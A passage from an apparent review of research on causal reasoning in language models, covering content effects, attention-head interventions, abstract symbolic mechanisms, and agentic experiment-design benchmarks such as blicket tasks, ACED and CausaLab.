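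In a further test, every model misinterpreted real data on Dutch research grants. When asked whether the data showed a bias towards men, the models either attributed the difference in success rates to gender or explained it with Simpson's paradox. A proper analysis supports neither explanation, because the differences within each discipline could be due to chance. Simpson's paradox is a textbook answer to questions about gender and admission rates, so the models may have matched the question to a familiar type and given the usual explanation. The study tested only models from 2024 and 2025.

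### Whether the written steps produce the answer

Models answer formal problems better when they write out their reasoning first, but that doesn't prove that the answer depends on what they write. *KisMATH* (2025) treats this as a causal question. The problem can affect the answer through the written steps (Problem → Steps → Answer) or directly. If it has only a direct effect, the content of the steps doesn't affect the answer, and the extra text must help in some other way.

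We can tell the two routes apart by changing a step in the model's working. In the sprinkler question, the working gives the chance of wet grass with the sprinkler off as 0.46. Suppose we change this to 0.96 and let the model continue from there. If the answer switches from yes to no, it depended on that figure. If the answer stays the same, the model either reached it by another route or corrected the error.

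Most of the evidence on formal causal problems is weaker than this, because it only compares the steps with the answer. Chen, Singh and colleagues examined a sample of wrong answers under CausalCoT and found that 86% had a correct graph but a mistake in the inference. One response to the Nuv question reversed the rule, reasoning that without Druk there would be no Plog, and gave the wrong answer that follows from that mistake. Very few responses gave an answer that contradicted their steps. We would see this if the steps produced the answer, but also if the model reached an answer early and wrote steps to match.

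Checking the steps separately can at least reveal right answers with bad reasoning and wrong answers with good reasoning. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (2026) uses prompts that require the arrows of the graph, a formal expression for the question and the mathematical working, as well as a yes or no. A program can then test whether the expression is valid. On CLadder, this would distinguish a model that averages over the weather from one that compares the first two numbers, even though both answer "yes".

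Training on causal problems may also make models' answers more consistent with their written reasoning. Dai and colleagues tested their trained models on medical, legal and tabular questions from RFEval, a benchmark for the faithfulness of written reasoning, and found an average improvement of 20.2% after training. None of these questions was a formal causal problem, so the effect extended beyond the type of problem used in training.

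## Sensitivity to irrelevant content and its source inside the network

The first section illustrated brittle pattern matching with two questions, one about Chicago and one about a painting. Chicago and the painting are both north of a person, Ali, and stay there when Ali turns around, so a sound reasoner should find the questions equally easy. Studdiford and Lupyan tested people and models on such questions, then switched off parts of the models to find the source of their errors.

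### Everyday questions for people and models

The dataset has 433 short questions in 11 categories. Some are about objects that move or change, and others are about directions, either relative to a person (in front, behind, left, right) or by compass. Each question has a blank and two possible answers. Sometimes the blank is the outcome. For example, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the model must choose whether the soup gets colder or warmer. Sometimes the blank is part of the cause. In that version, Ali turns on the stove, the soup gets colder, and the model must choose whether the soup was on the table or on the stove.

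In January 2025, 142 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, answered 55 questions each and were right 71% of the time. The researchers also tested 46 models. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, scored 90%, and GPT-5.2 scored 87%. Google's Gemma 4 31B was about as accurate as people. The smaller Gemma 4 12B scored 61%, but its pattern of right and wrong answers was the closest to people's.

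The table shows eight of the categories. A language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit. The last column shows the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's, on average, so a negative number means the wrong answer scored higher.

| What the question is about | People (% correct) | Gemma 4 12B (lead of correct answer) |
|---|---|---|
| An object whose state changes | 92 | 15.7 |
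| An object whose position changes | 88 | 12.0 |
| An object whose state stays the same | 79 | 2.7 |
| Front, back, left or right of a distant place | 75 | 4.5 |
| An object whose position stays the same | 70 | −1.0 |
| Front, back, left or right of a nearby object | 67 | 1.3 |
| Compass direction of a distant place | 64 | −2.5 |
| Compass direction of a nearby object | 58 | −7.3 |

The correlation between people and Gemma 4 12B was 0.89 across 22 averages, one for each combination of the 11 categories and two types of blank. This figure measures agreement about which kinds of question are hard, but agreement on individual questions within a category was only moderate.

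People's answers also depended on how the question was asked. Only 31% said that soup on the table gets colder when Ali turns on the stove, but 95% chose "table" when told that the soup got colder.

People tended to repeat these errors, so they were not just careless slips. The researchers tested a second group (70 people according to most of the paper, 49 according to one passage) and repeated questions that participants had got wrong. Scores on the two occasions correlated at 0.60, and the odds of a mistake the second time were 3.84 times as high after a mistake the first time. The researchers also checked whether some of the original participants were chatbots, which would make people and models agree for a trivial reason, and found no sign of a separate group.

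However, a wrong rule can produce a stable mistake as easily as pattern matching can. Someone who believes that turning around reverses compass directions will make the same mistake about every object. The paper's appendix, which prints the questions with particularly high or low scores, includes five pairs in which Ali turns around and the only difference is whether the object is Milwaukee or a box.

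| Question | Milwaukee (% correct) | Box (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| It was north of Ali. Where is it now? | 50 | 65 |
| It was south of Ali. Where is it now? | 64 | 38 |
| It was east of Ali. Where is it now? | 33 | 36 |
| It is now east of Ali. Where was it before? | 18 | 18 |
| It is now south of Ali. Where was it before? | 31 | 31 |

The averages are 39% and 38%. Only about 18 people answered each question, so individual differences mean little, but these results look more like the effect of a wrong rule about turning than a response to the object. The advantage for distant places in the category averages may instead come from the questions, which differ between categories. For example, many of those about distant places involve walking towards or away from a city.

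Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that a painting makes people think in terms of front and back. If so, people should do better on front-and-back questions when the object is nearby. The paper's discussion reports that they did, but in its results they got 67% correct for nearby objects and 75% for distant places.

A follow-up experiment gives better evidence because it changed only the object. It used six scenarios with 16 objects each. When Ali turned on the stove while coffee was on the table, 79% of people said the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew on the table. Across the 96 questions, Gemma 4 12B's answers correlated with people's at 0.40.

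Some of this sensitivity is reasonable. People often heat stew on a stove but seldom coffee, so a reader may assume that Ali is about to heat the stew. The object is relevant if it suggests what someone will do next. Some of the official answers are also debatable. In the main experiment, fewer than 10% of people agreed that a bowling ball is still close to Ali after Ali throws it.

### Attention heads, patching and ablation

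To find out why models make these errors, researchers have to look at how they process a question. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers updates in turn. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information from one token to another. From each token's list, a head computes three shorter lists, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the values:

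output at token i = Σ_j w_ij v_j, where w_ij is proportional to exp(q_i · k_j / √d).

Here q, k and v are the query, key and value, and d is the number of entries in the query. The model adds the output to the current token's list. In the painting question, one head might carry "North" to the place where the answer goes, while another carries "painting". After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into logits.

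Attention weights show where a head gets its information, but not whether that information affects the answer. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews research showing that attention patterns don't reliably indicate what matters, and argues for changing a head and measuring the result. This applies Pearl's distinction between observation and intervention to the network itself.

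*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes two such interventions. In patching, researchers run the model on two prompts and copy part of its activity from one run into the other. In ablation, they replace a component's output with zero or its average, which removes any information it carried about the prompt.

Studdiford and Lupyan used patching to classify heads. For each question, they wrote three versions with a different relation, such as "south of" instead of "north of", and three with different content, such as a statue instead of a painting. Suppose the correct answer leads by 2.0 in the original question. Copying one head's activity from the "south" version reduces the lead by 1.5, to 0.5, while copying it from the "statue" version reduces it by only 0.1, to 1.9. This head is sensitive to abstract structure, and a head with the opposite pattern is sensitive to content. The researchers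 averaged these changes over all the questions and ranked the heads by the difference between the two averages, so a head that carries both kinds of information equally ends up in the middle.

They did this for Gemma 4 12B and 14 other models, then ablated the top heads in each ranking, starting with a few and increasing to half of the network's heads. For comparison, they also ablated random heads.

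The models' answers quickly became less like people's when the researchers removed content-sensitive heads. In Gemma 4 12B, the correlation with human accuracy was about 0.2 lower than after removing the same number of abstraction-sensitive or random heads. Across all 15 models, the gap was about 0.13. The activity of content-sensitive heads also better predicted human accuracy on new questions, but it explained at most 5% more of the variance after controls for category, type of blank and simple word statistics. The researchers conclude that the models answer like people because they match patterns, and that people also rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday causal reasoning.

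### What the ablations can show

The ablation result in the follow-up experiment was almost inevitable, because the questions within a scenario differ only in the object, and a head that ignores the object cannot make the answers differ. Any resemblance between models and people in these differences has to come from parts of the model that are sensitive to content. It is more informative that the same objects tend to mislead both people and models, which the answers alone show.

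The main experiment avoids this problem because its questions also differ in structure. But removing content-sensitive heads in that experiment also made the models less accurate. Across the 15 models, it reduced the correct answer's lead by about 0.26 more than removing random heads did. The models may rely heavily on these heads to answer correctly, in which case a model without them would resemble people less because it answers badly. This explanation does not fit Gemma 4 12B, where removing content-sensitive heads harmed the match with people more than removing random heads did, even though it harmed accuracy less. That result is the best evidence for Studdiford and Lupyan's view, but it comes from one model.

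The models also contained heads that responded to abstract structure, but removing them had about as little effect on how closely the models matched people as removing random heads did. The models may still have used abstract structure. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* notes that researchers can remove most of a model's heads without catastrophic loss, so other heads may have taken over. The scores may also miss important heads, because Studdiford and Lupyan saved computing time by estimating each head's score from what it adds directly to the final answer. A head that identifies an abstract relation early and passes it to later heads would score low. However, the researchers report that their estimates agreed well with the effects of removing single heads.

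The most accurate models were among those that resembled people least, and the researchers could not look inside them. Studdiford and Lupyan guess that these models still match patterns but have learned which abstractions suit the task, though they say they can't draw a strong conclusion. Researchers could check this in DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, but the study used it only through an online service. R1 did resemble people in that it wrote more reasoning for questions that people found harder, even within the same category. A model can therefore have difficulty with the same questions as people without making the same mistakes.

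Language models and people can make similar errors for different reasons. The models learn from text that people wrote, so they could reproduce people's mistakes without sharing the process that led to them.

### Content effects in logic

The same issue arises in logic, where psychologists have documented the influence of content for decades. A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Suppose that every student reads and that some readers write essays. It does not follow that some students write essays, because the readers who write essays might not be students. Yet people are much more likely to accept this invalid argument than one of the same form that concludes that some students are professors. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, participants wrongly accepted about 90% of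 invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

The selection task that Peter Wason introduced in the 1960s shows a similar effect in people. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and participants must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The correct choice is D and 7, because only a card with D and without 3 can break the rule, but most people choose D and 3. When the rule is instead that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16", many more people correctly choose "beer" and "16".

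Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave new versions of both tasks to people and to models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Google's PaLM 2. Both groups judged syllogisms more accurately when the believable answer was also the logical one, and both tended to do better on realistic Wason rules than on arbitrary ones. When they got the Wason task wrong, people tended to pick the cards named in the rule, whereas models more often picked a card that could not break it, such as F. How the researchers scored the models' answers affected this difference, but it is still a reason not to assume that people and models reason in the same way because they show the same bias.

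Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the bias. Models may copy the faulty inferences that people write down. Or people and models may both learn to rely on content because it usually helps, since most situations people encounter and most text models predict agree with what is already known. They propose changing the training data to see which explanation is right.

Newer models have the same bias when they answer directly. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested models from Alibaba and Google on syllogisms about familiar categories, such as labradors and dogs. The table shows the percentage of syllogisms that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B judged correctly.

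| Argument | Conclusion in the real world | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Valid | False | 60.9 | 93.1 |
| Invalid | True | 67.5 | 86.6 |
| Invalid | False | 98.0 | 100.0 |

The content effect here is the average gain in accuracy when the conclusion's truth agrees with the argument's validity. For direct answers this is ½[(100.0 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)], or about 35 percentage points. Step-by-step reasoning reduced it to about 10 points, and in the newer Qwen3 14B it fell from 21 points to 1. The effect still matters enough that a 2026 competition for language systems lowered each system's score according to the size of its content effect (*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, 2026).

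Bertolazzi and colleagues also found a likely source of the bias inside the models. They took a model's average activity when it judged arguments valid and subtracted its average activity when it judged them invalid. The result is a direction in the space of possible activity. They computed a second direction in the same way for statements the model judged true or false. The similarity between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The validity and truth directions had a similarity between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two models above, while the validity direction had a similarity close to 0 with the direction for an unrelated judgment, such as whether a request is harmful.

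The overlap affects answers. Adding the "true" direction to a model's activity could make it call an invalid argument valid. Adding a different vector, which separates the tasks of judging validity and judging truth, reduced Qwen2.5 32B's content effect from 35 points to 7 and left its overall accuracy almost unchanged, a more specific result than removing whole heads. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from training text in which most valid arguments also have true premises.

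### Competence and performance

Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows or can work out, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. For example, a tired accountant may get a sum wrong but still know how to add. Defenders of language models can explain many failures this way, while critics can reply that a skill that disappears when a noun changes was never general. Studdiford and Lupyan argue that the standard should be the same for people and models, so if sensitivity to content proves that models don't really reason, it proves the same about people.

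That argument is sound, but quick answers underestimate what both people and models can do with more time. People who give the wrong compass direction can often see the mistake when they stop to think. In Lampinen and colleagues' version of the Wason task, the slowest 15% of participants, who took more than 80 seconds, scored above chance on realistic rules, though not on arbitrary ones. Similarly, step-by-step reasoning almost removed the content effect in models' answers to syllogisms, even though validity and truth overlapped just as much inside the models as before.

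Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, looked for hidden competence more directly. They gave eight open models 80 CLadder questions in which the stated evidence contradicts common sense. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on other questions where the evidence and common sense agree. On the 80 questions, the probe identified the correct answer at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time. Most of the models' scores look more like guessing than the return to common sense that Ding and Zhang describe, which would put accuracy far below 50%.

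A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use to answer. The researchers tested this on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Erasing the direction in the model's activity that carries the answer removed 96% of the difference between its outputs for a commonsense question and its reverse, so the model does use that direction in some way. Yet pushing the activity along the same direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. Copying in the model's whole internal state from a similar commonsense question corrected 57% of its wrong answers, but the researchers copied it near the end of the network, where it may just have carried over the other question's answer. The study shows that a wrong answer is weak evidence of missing information, but not that the models had completed the reasoning and failed only to report it.

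### Abstract variables and narrow rules

Pattern matching and reasoning are compatible if some patterns are not tied to particular words. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's Llama 3 70B on a task that used random tokens, so the words themselves could not help. The model was given two groups of three tokens that followed the pattern ABA or ABB, and had to complete a third group made of new tokens. It was right 95% of the time.

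The researchers identified the responsible heads by patching between sequences such as "dog cat dog" and "cat dog dog". Both end in "dog", but the last token repeats the first in one sequence and the second in the other. If copying a head's activity between them changes the model's answer to fit the other pattern, the head must be carrying the token's role and not the token itself. They found a process with three stages:

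- heads in the early layers label each token as A or B according to which tokens match;
- heads in the middle layers predict whether A or B comes next;
- heads in the late layers look up the token that has this label in the current group.

This is close to what people usually mean by abstract reasoning, although an ABA pattern is far simpler than a causal graph. The early heads affect the answer only through later ones, so Studdiford and Lupyan's direct estimates could miss their contribution.

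Whether a network develops such a mechanism depends on its training. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on a similar task and controlled how often particular tokens appeared in only one role. To test for an abstract mechanism, they changed the network's internal label from A to B, or from B to A, and counted how often the answer switched to match. When every token could take either role in training, the answer switched 98% of the time. When each token always had the same role, the answer almost never switched, because the network could rely on the tokens instead. Both kinds of network scored almost perfectly on new problems like those in training.

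The difference appeared when Li and Webb reversed the tokens' usual roles. Networks that had learned fixed roles from a vocabulary of only 100 tokens failed, while those with larger vocabularies still worked. Everyday text contains many fixed associations, such as stew with stoves, which may be why models that can handle random tokens still make mistakes about everyday situations. This explanation would also fit the collider tests, where most models reasoned about random names as consistently as about real ones.

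Correct answers can also come from many narrow rules working together. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how Llama 3 8B and three other models solve problems such as 226 − 68 without writing any steps. They focused on neurons, which are much smaller units than attention heads. One neuron becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to different features of the numbers, such as whether both are odd. Each rule is too crude to give the answer alone, but together they give 158 the highest logit. About 200 neurons per layer were enough for high accuracy, and the researchers matched 91% of the most important ones to a simple rule.

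They conclude that the models neither follow a general method for arithmetic nor memorise the answers. If causal judgments work in the same way, a model could be right about most familiar cases and fail where too few of its rules apply. A model can also combine general reasoning with knowledge about specific content. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) found a set of components that derive valid conclusions from syllogisms regardless of their content. They also found other attention heads that carry commonsense knowledge and partly interfere with the result.

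All these interventions share a limit. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out that ablating or patching a component shows how the change affects a model's output on the prompts researchers tried, but not that the component is the only mechanism behind the behaviour or that it plays the same role on other prompts. Several explanations may predict the same results for every intervention so far. In the case of Ali and the painting, "these heads match patterns" and "these heads identify the object for a later calculation" both predict that the answers will change when researchers turn the heads off. To tell them apart, researchers would need an intervention for which the two explanations predict different answers. For example, they could change only the relation that a later head receives and check whether the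 answer changes in the same way for a painting, a box and a city.

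## Choosing experiments and using their results

Choosing an experiment that can distinguish between two explanations is also a demanding test for a language model. In most of the tests so far, someone else chose the questions and the facts the model received. An agent, a model that takes actions and sees their results, must decide what to vary, find out whether something that accompanies an effect causes it, and stop once it has enough evidence.

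The choice of experiment matters for the two lawns with matching records, one in the rain and one under glass. Forcing the sprinkler on every night would do little to tell them apart, because the grass would be wet on 89% of mornings in the rain and 83% under glass. Forcing it off would separate them quickly, because the grass would be wet on 46% of mornings in the rain and 75% under glass. Forcing it on would take more than ten times as many nights to give equally strong evidence. A model may correctly state that interventions reveal more than observations and still pick an uninformative intervention.

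### Machines with an OR rule or an AND rule

Developmental psychologists study this skill with the blicket detector, a machine that lights up when someone puts certain objects, called blickets, on it. Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced it in 2000. Under an OR rule, any one blicket lights up the machine. Under an AND rule, all the blickets must be on it together. The player tries out objects, then says which ones are blickets and which rule applies.

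AND rules take longer to find even for a perfect reasoner. Suppose two of four objects are blickets and the player tests each object alone. Under an OR rule, the machine lights up twice, which shows both which objects are blickets and what the rule is. Under an AND rule, the machine never lights up, and 11 sets of blickets remain possible: six pairs, four triples and all four objects.

In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned the task into a text game for models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The models reliably found OR rules but struggled with AND rules, regardless of model size, developer or prompt style. Lower scores alone don't prove a bias, because AND rules need more tests. But even when compared with a player acting at random under the same rule, the best models explored more efficiently when the rule was OR.

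In another experiment, the models read a record of tests instead of running their own. They first saw the machine respond to other objects in a way that suggested an OR rule, suggested an AND rule, or left the rule open. They then read that objects A and B did nothing alone, while A and C together lit the machine. Nobody had tried C alone, so either C is enough by itself (OR) or the machine needs both (AND), and calling A a blicket assumes AND. The models' answers resembled those of adults in earlier studies more than those of young children, who accept AND rules more readily when the evidence supports them. Favouring OR is a reasonable starting assumption when the evidence fits both rules, and is an error only when the evidence points to AND. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models picked up this preference for OR from human text.

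The researchers removed most of the bias by changing how the models searched. The models first listed many hypotheses, and the researchers discarded duplicates and gave the rest equal weight. They then told the models to choose actions that would eliminate as many hypotheses as possible. With enough hypotheses on the list, models did as well on AND rules as on OR rules, even with eight objects. So the models could test an AND rule once it was on the list, and much of the original problem was that they hadn't generated it as a hypothesis.

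In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) made the task harder by changing the rule partway through. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a four-stage plan (single objects, combinations, reflection, verification) and, in another version, added a software monitor that checked for signs that the old rule had stopped working. The plan accounted for 94% of the gain in accuracy, while the monitor mainly kept the model from settling on the outdated rule. However, the most important new idea, that the rule appeared to have changed, came from the monitor rather than the model.

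### Choosing tests and watching them

Most evidence that adults are bad at AND rules comes from experiments where they watched someone else's tests. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let 102 adults choose their own tests, while another 102 watched those tests and their results. Each person was tested on four objects and one rule. Six models also chose their own tests, in 24 games per rule. The table shows how often the models, and the adults who chose their own tests, got both the objects and the rule right.

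| Player | OR rule (%) | AND rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94 | 67 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 92 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79 | 42 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 100 | 33 |
| o4-mini | 75 | 25 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 46 | 4 |

Under the AND rule, 69% of the adults who chose their tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched. The adult bias therefore depends partly on how the experiment is set up. Four of the six models did clearly worse than the adults who chose their tests, so they are "adult-like" only in comparison with the adults who watched.

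GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules. In the games it solved under the AND rule, it used 10.4 tests on average, compared with 11.2 for successful adults. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that models lag behind the "top" human players, but they selected those players, six per rule, for their perfect answers.

A third group, of 102 adults, proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's tests. Only 12% of them found the right objects under the AND rule, a smaller share than in the group that only watched. Planning a test apparently helps little unless the planner sees its result. Samiei and colleagues say that models don't consistently gain from choosing their own tests, but the models chose tests in all 288 of their games, so the study has no games without choosing for comparison.

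*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison. In its invented laboratory, agents change properties of one crystal, such as its radiation, then predict the resonance frequency of another crystal that obeys the same equations. They must also state the causal graph. On four-variable problems, when the researchers replaced GPT-5 mini's own experiments with a well-chosen series, its predictions improved from 48% to 90% correct, but it recovered less of the graph. The supplied experiments helped the model fit an equation but didn't help it work out which variables affected which.

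The same gap appeared in a stronger model. On six-variable problems, GPT-5.2 predicted 92% of frequencies correctly from observations alone, but its graphs had an F1 score of 0.47 out of 1. When it could also intervene, its prediction accuracy fell to 80% and its F1 score rose to 0.80. A correct prediction is therefore weak evidence that a model has found the mechanism.

### Looking for confirmation

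A reasoner can also waste experiments on results it already expects. In 1960, Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule, and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. The rule was "any three increasing numbers". Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" may propose 8, 10, 12, hear "yes" and become more confident in the wrong rule. Only six people were right the first time they announced a rule. For every triple that fit their current guess, these six had proposed 1.79 that did not, compared with 0.24 for the others.

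*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on this game, counting Alibaba's Qwen3 models separately with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each model had up to 45 turns to find rules such as "all three numbers are odd". Every model proposed more triples that fit its guess than triples that didn't. Success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 model without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and models that more often proposed triples that didn't fit their guess tended to succeed more often.

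A test that fits the guess can still refute it. If the guess is "increasing numbers" and the true rule is "increasing even numbers", then 1, 2, 3 fits the guess, but testing it shows that the guess is wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this objection, which psychologists raised in 1987, and reply that their hidden rules are mostly broad. The ratio is therefore a fair measure in this game, but not in every investigation.

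The researchers tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for people. In the first, the player takes a property of the last triple and proposes its opposite. In the second, the player looks for two rules, "DAX" for triples that fit and "MED" for those that don't, so a triple that doesn't fit DAX is evidence about MED. According to the paper, such prompts raised success from 42% to 56% on average, which matches its results for the six models that reasoned first. For the five that did not, the opposites prompt raised the average from 19% to 25%, but the two-rule prompt lowered it to 13%.

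Step-by-step reasoning did not reduce the bias. With reasoning, Qwen3 32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41%, but its ratio of contradicting to agreeing tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The improvement must have come from something else, perhaps better guesses from the same evidence.

Training may give a more lasting improvement than prompting. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B only on number games, using tests it had proposed under the opposites prompt. It then did better on the blicket task without the prompt, though not as well as with the prompt. It also became better at correcting its mathematics, solving 60% of a set of competition problems with up to five retries, up from 33%. The 32-billion-parameter version showed no significant gain in mathematics.

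Current models differ widely in confirmation bias. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports an effect of 42 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, but no detectable effect for Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Opus 5. The bias is therefore not an unavoidable result of learning from human text.

### Repairing a hidden system

The blicket and number games have few possible actions, and the player knows what kind of answer to look for. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) removes both aids. In its main part, ACED-Repair, the agent must find out why the output of a system such as a greenhouse, data centre or hospital ward has dropped, and recommend a fix. It can observe 26 signals and set about 25 controls. Some controls act on the hidden cause, while others relieve the symptoms, do harm or do nothing.

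In one greenhouse, irrigation runs at 12.1 pulses a day when the best setting is 25.6. The shortfall causes a hidden nutrient problem, which damages the leaves and lowers the yield. Dead leaf tissue is a sign of this problem. Canopy temperature and soil moisture are also correlated with yield, but only because all three depend on when the crop was planted. Correcting the irrigation raises a typical unit's yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week.

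The names, units and story are realistic, but the researchers assigned the causal roles at random, so irrigation might do nothing in another greenhouse. An agent that relies on what it has read about greenhouses will often test the wrong things. The random assignment rules out recall as an explanation for success, but it also takes away knowledge that would help with a real greenhouse.

The agent has 15 experiments. In each one, it either records 400 units as they are or sets any combination of controls on 400 new units. It can also run Python code on the results. At the end, the researchers simulate its recommended fix and calculate the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

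B = (result with the fix − result with no change) / (result with the best fix − result with no change).

Harmful fixes score 0, and a fix passes if B is at least 0.9. If the corrected irrigation is the best fix for the greenhouse, a passing recommendation must bring the yield to about 1,005. The agent must also name a sign of the hidden cause, list the misleading signals and say which direction each lever works in. The researchers accept an answer only if both the fix and this explanation pass.

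The study tested 12 models on 54 systems, six for each of nine causal structures. On average over three runs, GPT-6 Astra's answers were accepted in 43% of systems, GPT-6.1 Sol's in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5's in 17%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models were below 4%. Judged on its fixes alone, Astra passed in 53% of systems.

The models' success depended heavily on the structure of the system. The best models fixed more than 70% of the systems in which one control improves the reported result but not the true one. When a single control had to be set within a narrow range, Astra fixed 72% of the systems and Opus 37%. When two controls worked mainly in combination, Astra fixed 61% and Opus only 3%. None of the models fixed more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes, or of those in which a treatment helps one subgroup and harms another.

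### Answering a question and finding it

A second part of the benchmark, ACED-Query, includes questions that name the comparison to make, such as whether one variable affects another, but the agent still has to request the data. Nine of 17 models scored at least 96% on these questions with at least one agent design. Guessing without data scored about 50%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the nine and had a perfect score in one design, but it almost never repaired a system. The two GPT-6 models were not among the nine, as their best scores were 94% and 92%, but they were the best at repairs. A model's skill at answering a causal question it is given is evidently a poor predictor of its skill at finding the question, so the formal question sets are also a limited measure of its usefulness as an investigator.

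The two parts also differ in other ways. ACED-Query's variables fall into a few categories and the agent can observe all of them, whereas the repairs involve hidden causes and continuous doses. So we can't attribute the whole gap to the missing question. The reversed order of the models is harder to explain by difficulty alone, because a uniformly harder test should lower every model's score without reversing their ranking.

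### Where investigations stop

Because the researchers can simulate every experiment an agent runs, they can see how far each agent got. The table shows the percentage of systems in which an agent reached each milestone during its first run, so its last column differs slightly from the averages above.

| Model | Tested a true lever alone | Also in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained it |
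|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67 | 63 | 33 | 33 | 11 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 67 | 59 | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| All 12 models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 20 | 11 |

The GPT-6 models nearly always found a true lever and moved it the right way. They mostly failed at the next step, usually because the fix lacked a second control or the right dose. Opus often failed earlier, by never testing a true lever alone or by testing it only in the harmful direction. Across all the models, agents that had tested a working fix recommended it 95% of the time.

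A simple program fixed 51% of the systems, almost as many as the best model, Astra, which fixed 53%. The program measures the system once, ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome, tests the top three in both directions, and adjusts the dose of the best one or two. It uses correlation only to decide what to test first, and its experiments then reveal which controls are causes, so its success does not show that correlation is as good as causal reasoning. The program also has an advantage over the agents because it keeps all its data in memory. However, it explains the mechanism badly and fixed none of the systems with two independent causes or opposing subgroups.

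Conventional methods also outperformed language models in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026), which tested how well they could recover a causal graph within a limited number of interventions. A standard algorithm that chose its interventions step by step had an F1 score of 42.7%, compared with 31.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 22.9% for GPT-5.4 and 23.6% for arrows drawn at random. The models lost precision because they drew too many arrows. Deb and colleagues treat these figures as a check on the benchmark, which they still plan to adjust, partly because random graphs score so high.

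### What causes the failures

Some failures are mistakes about cause and effect. In several of ACED's structures, the correlation has the opposite sign from the causal effect, so an agent that trusts it will turn a lever in the harmful direction and conclude that the lever is useless. This would explain part of Opus's drop from 59% to 44% between the first two milestones.

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much survivorship bias hurts agents that design drones. The agents see records only of drones that came back. A working antenna attracts enemy fire, so most of these drones have damaged antennas. Strengthening the antenna therefore looks sensible, but it lowers survival. When the records included a balanced sample, average survival rose from 63.8% to 72.5%.

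The best of the 30 models in that study, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 68.0% survival across all scenarios, while the best possible designs reach 78% to 85%. Other language models graded the final reports and gave any credit for causal reasoning in only 5% to 7% of sessions. Even successful designs therefore came largely from trial and error. In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 found a suitably weak antenna and reached 70% survival, but then submitted a stronger antenna.

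An agent can also fail because it runs out of experiments before it finds the right pair of controls, even if it understands confounding perfectly. In ACED, doubling Opus's budget to 30 experiments raised its acceptance rate from 17% to 30%. In CausaLab, however, both successful and failed runs left about half of their interventions unused. The failed runs tended to end with a hypothesis that contradicted data the agent had already collected. Making the agent check its hypothesis against those data before answering raised accuracy from 48% to 60%.

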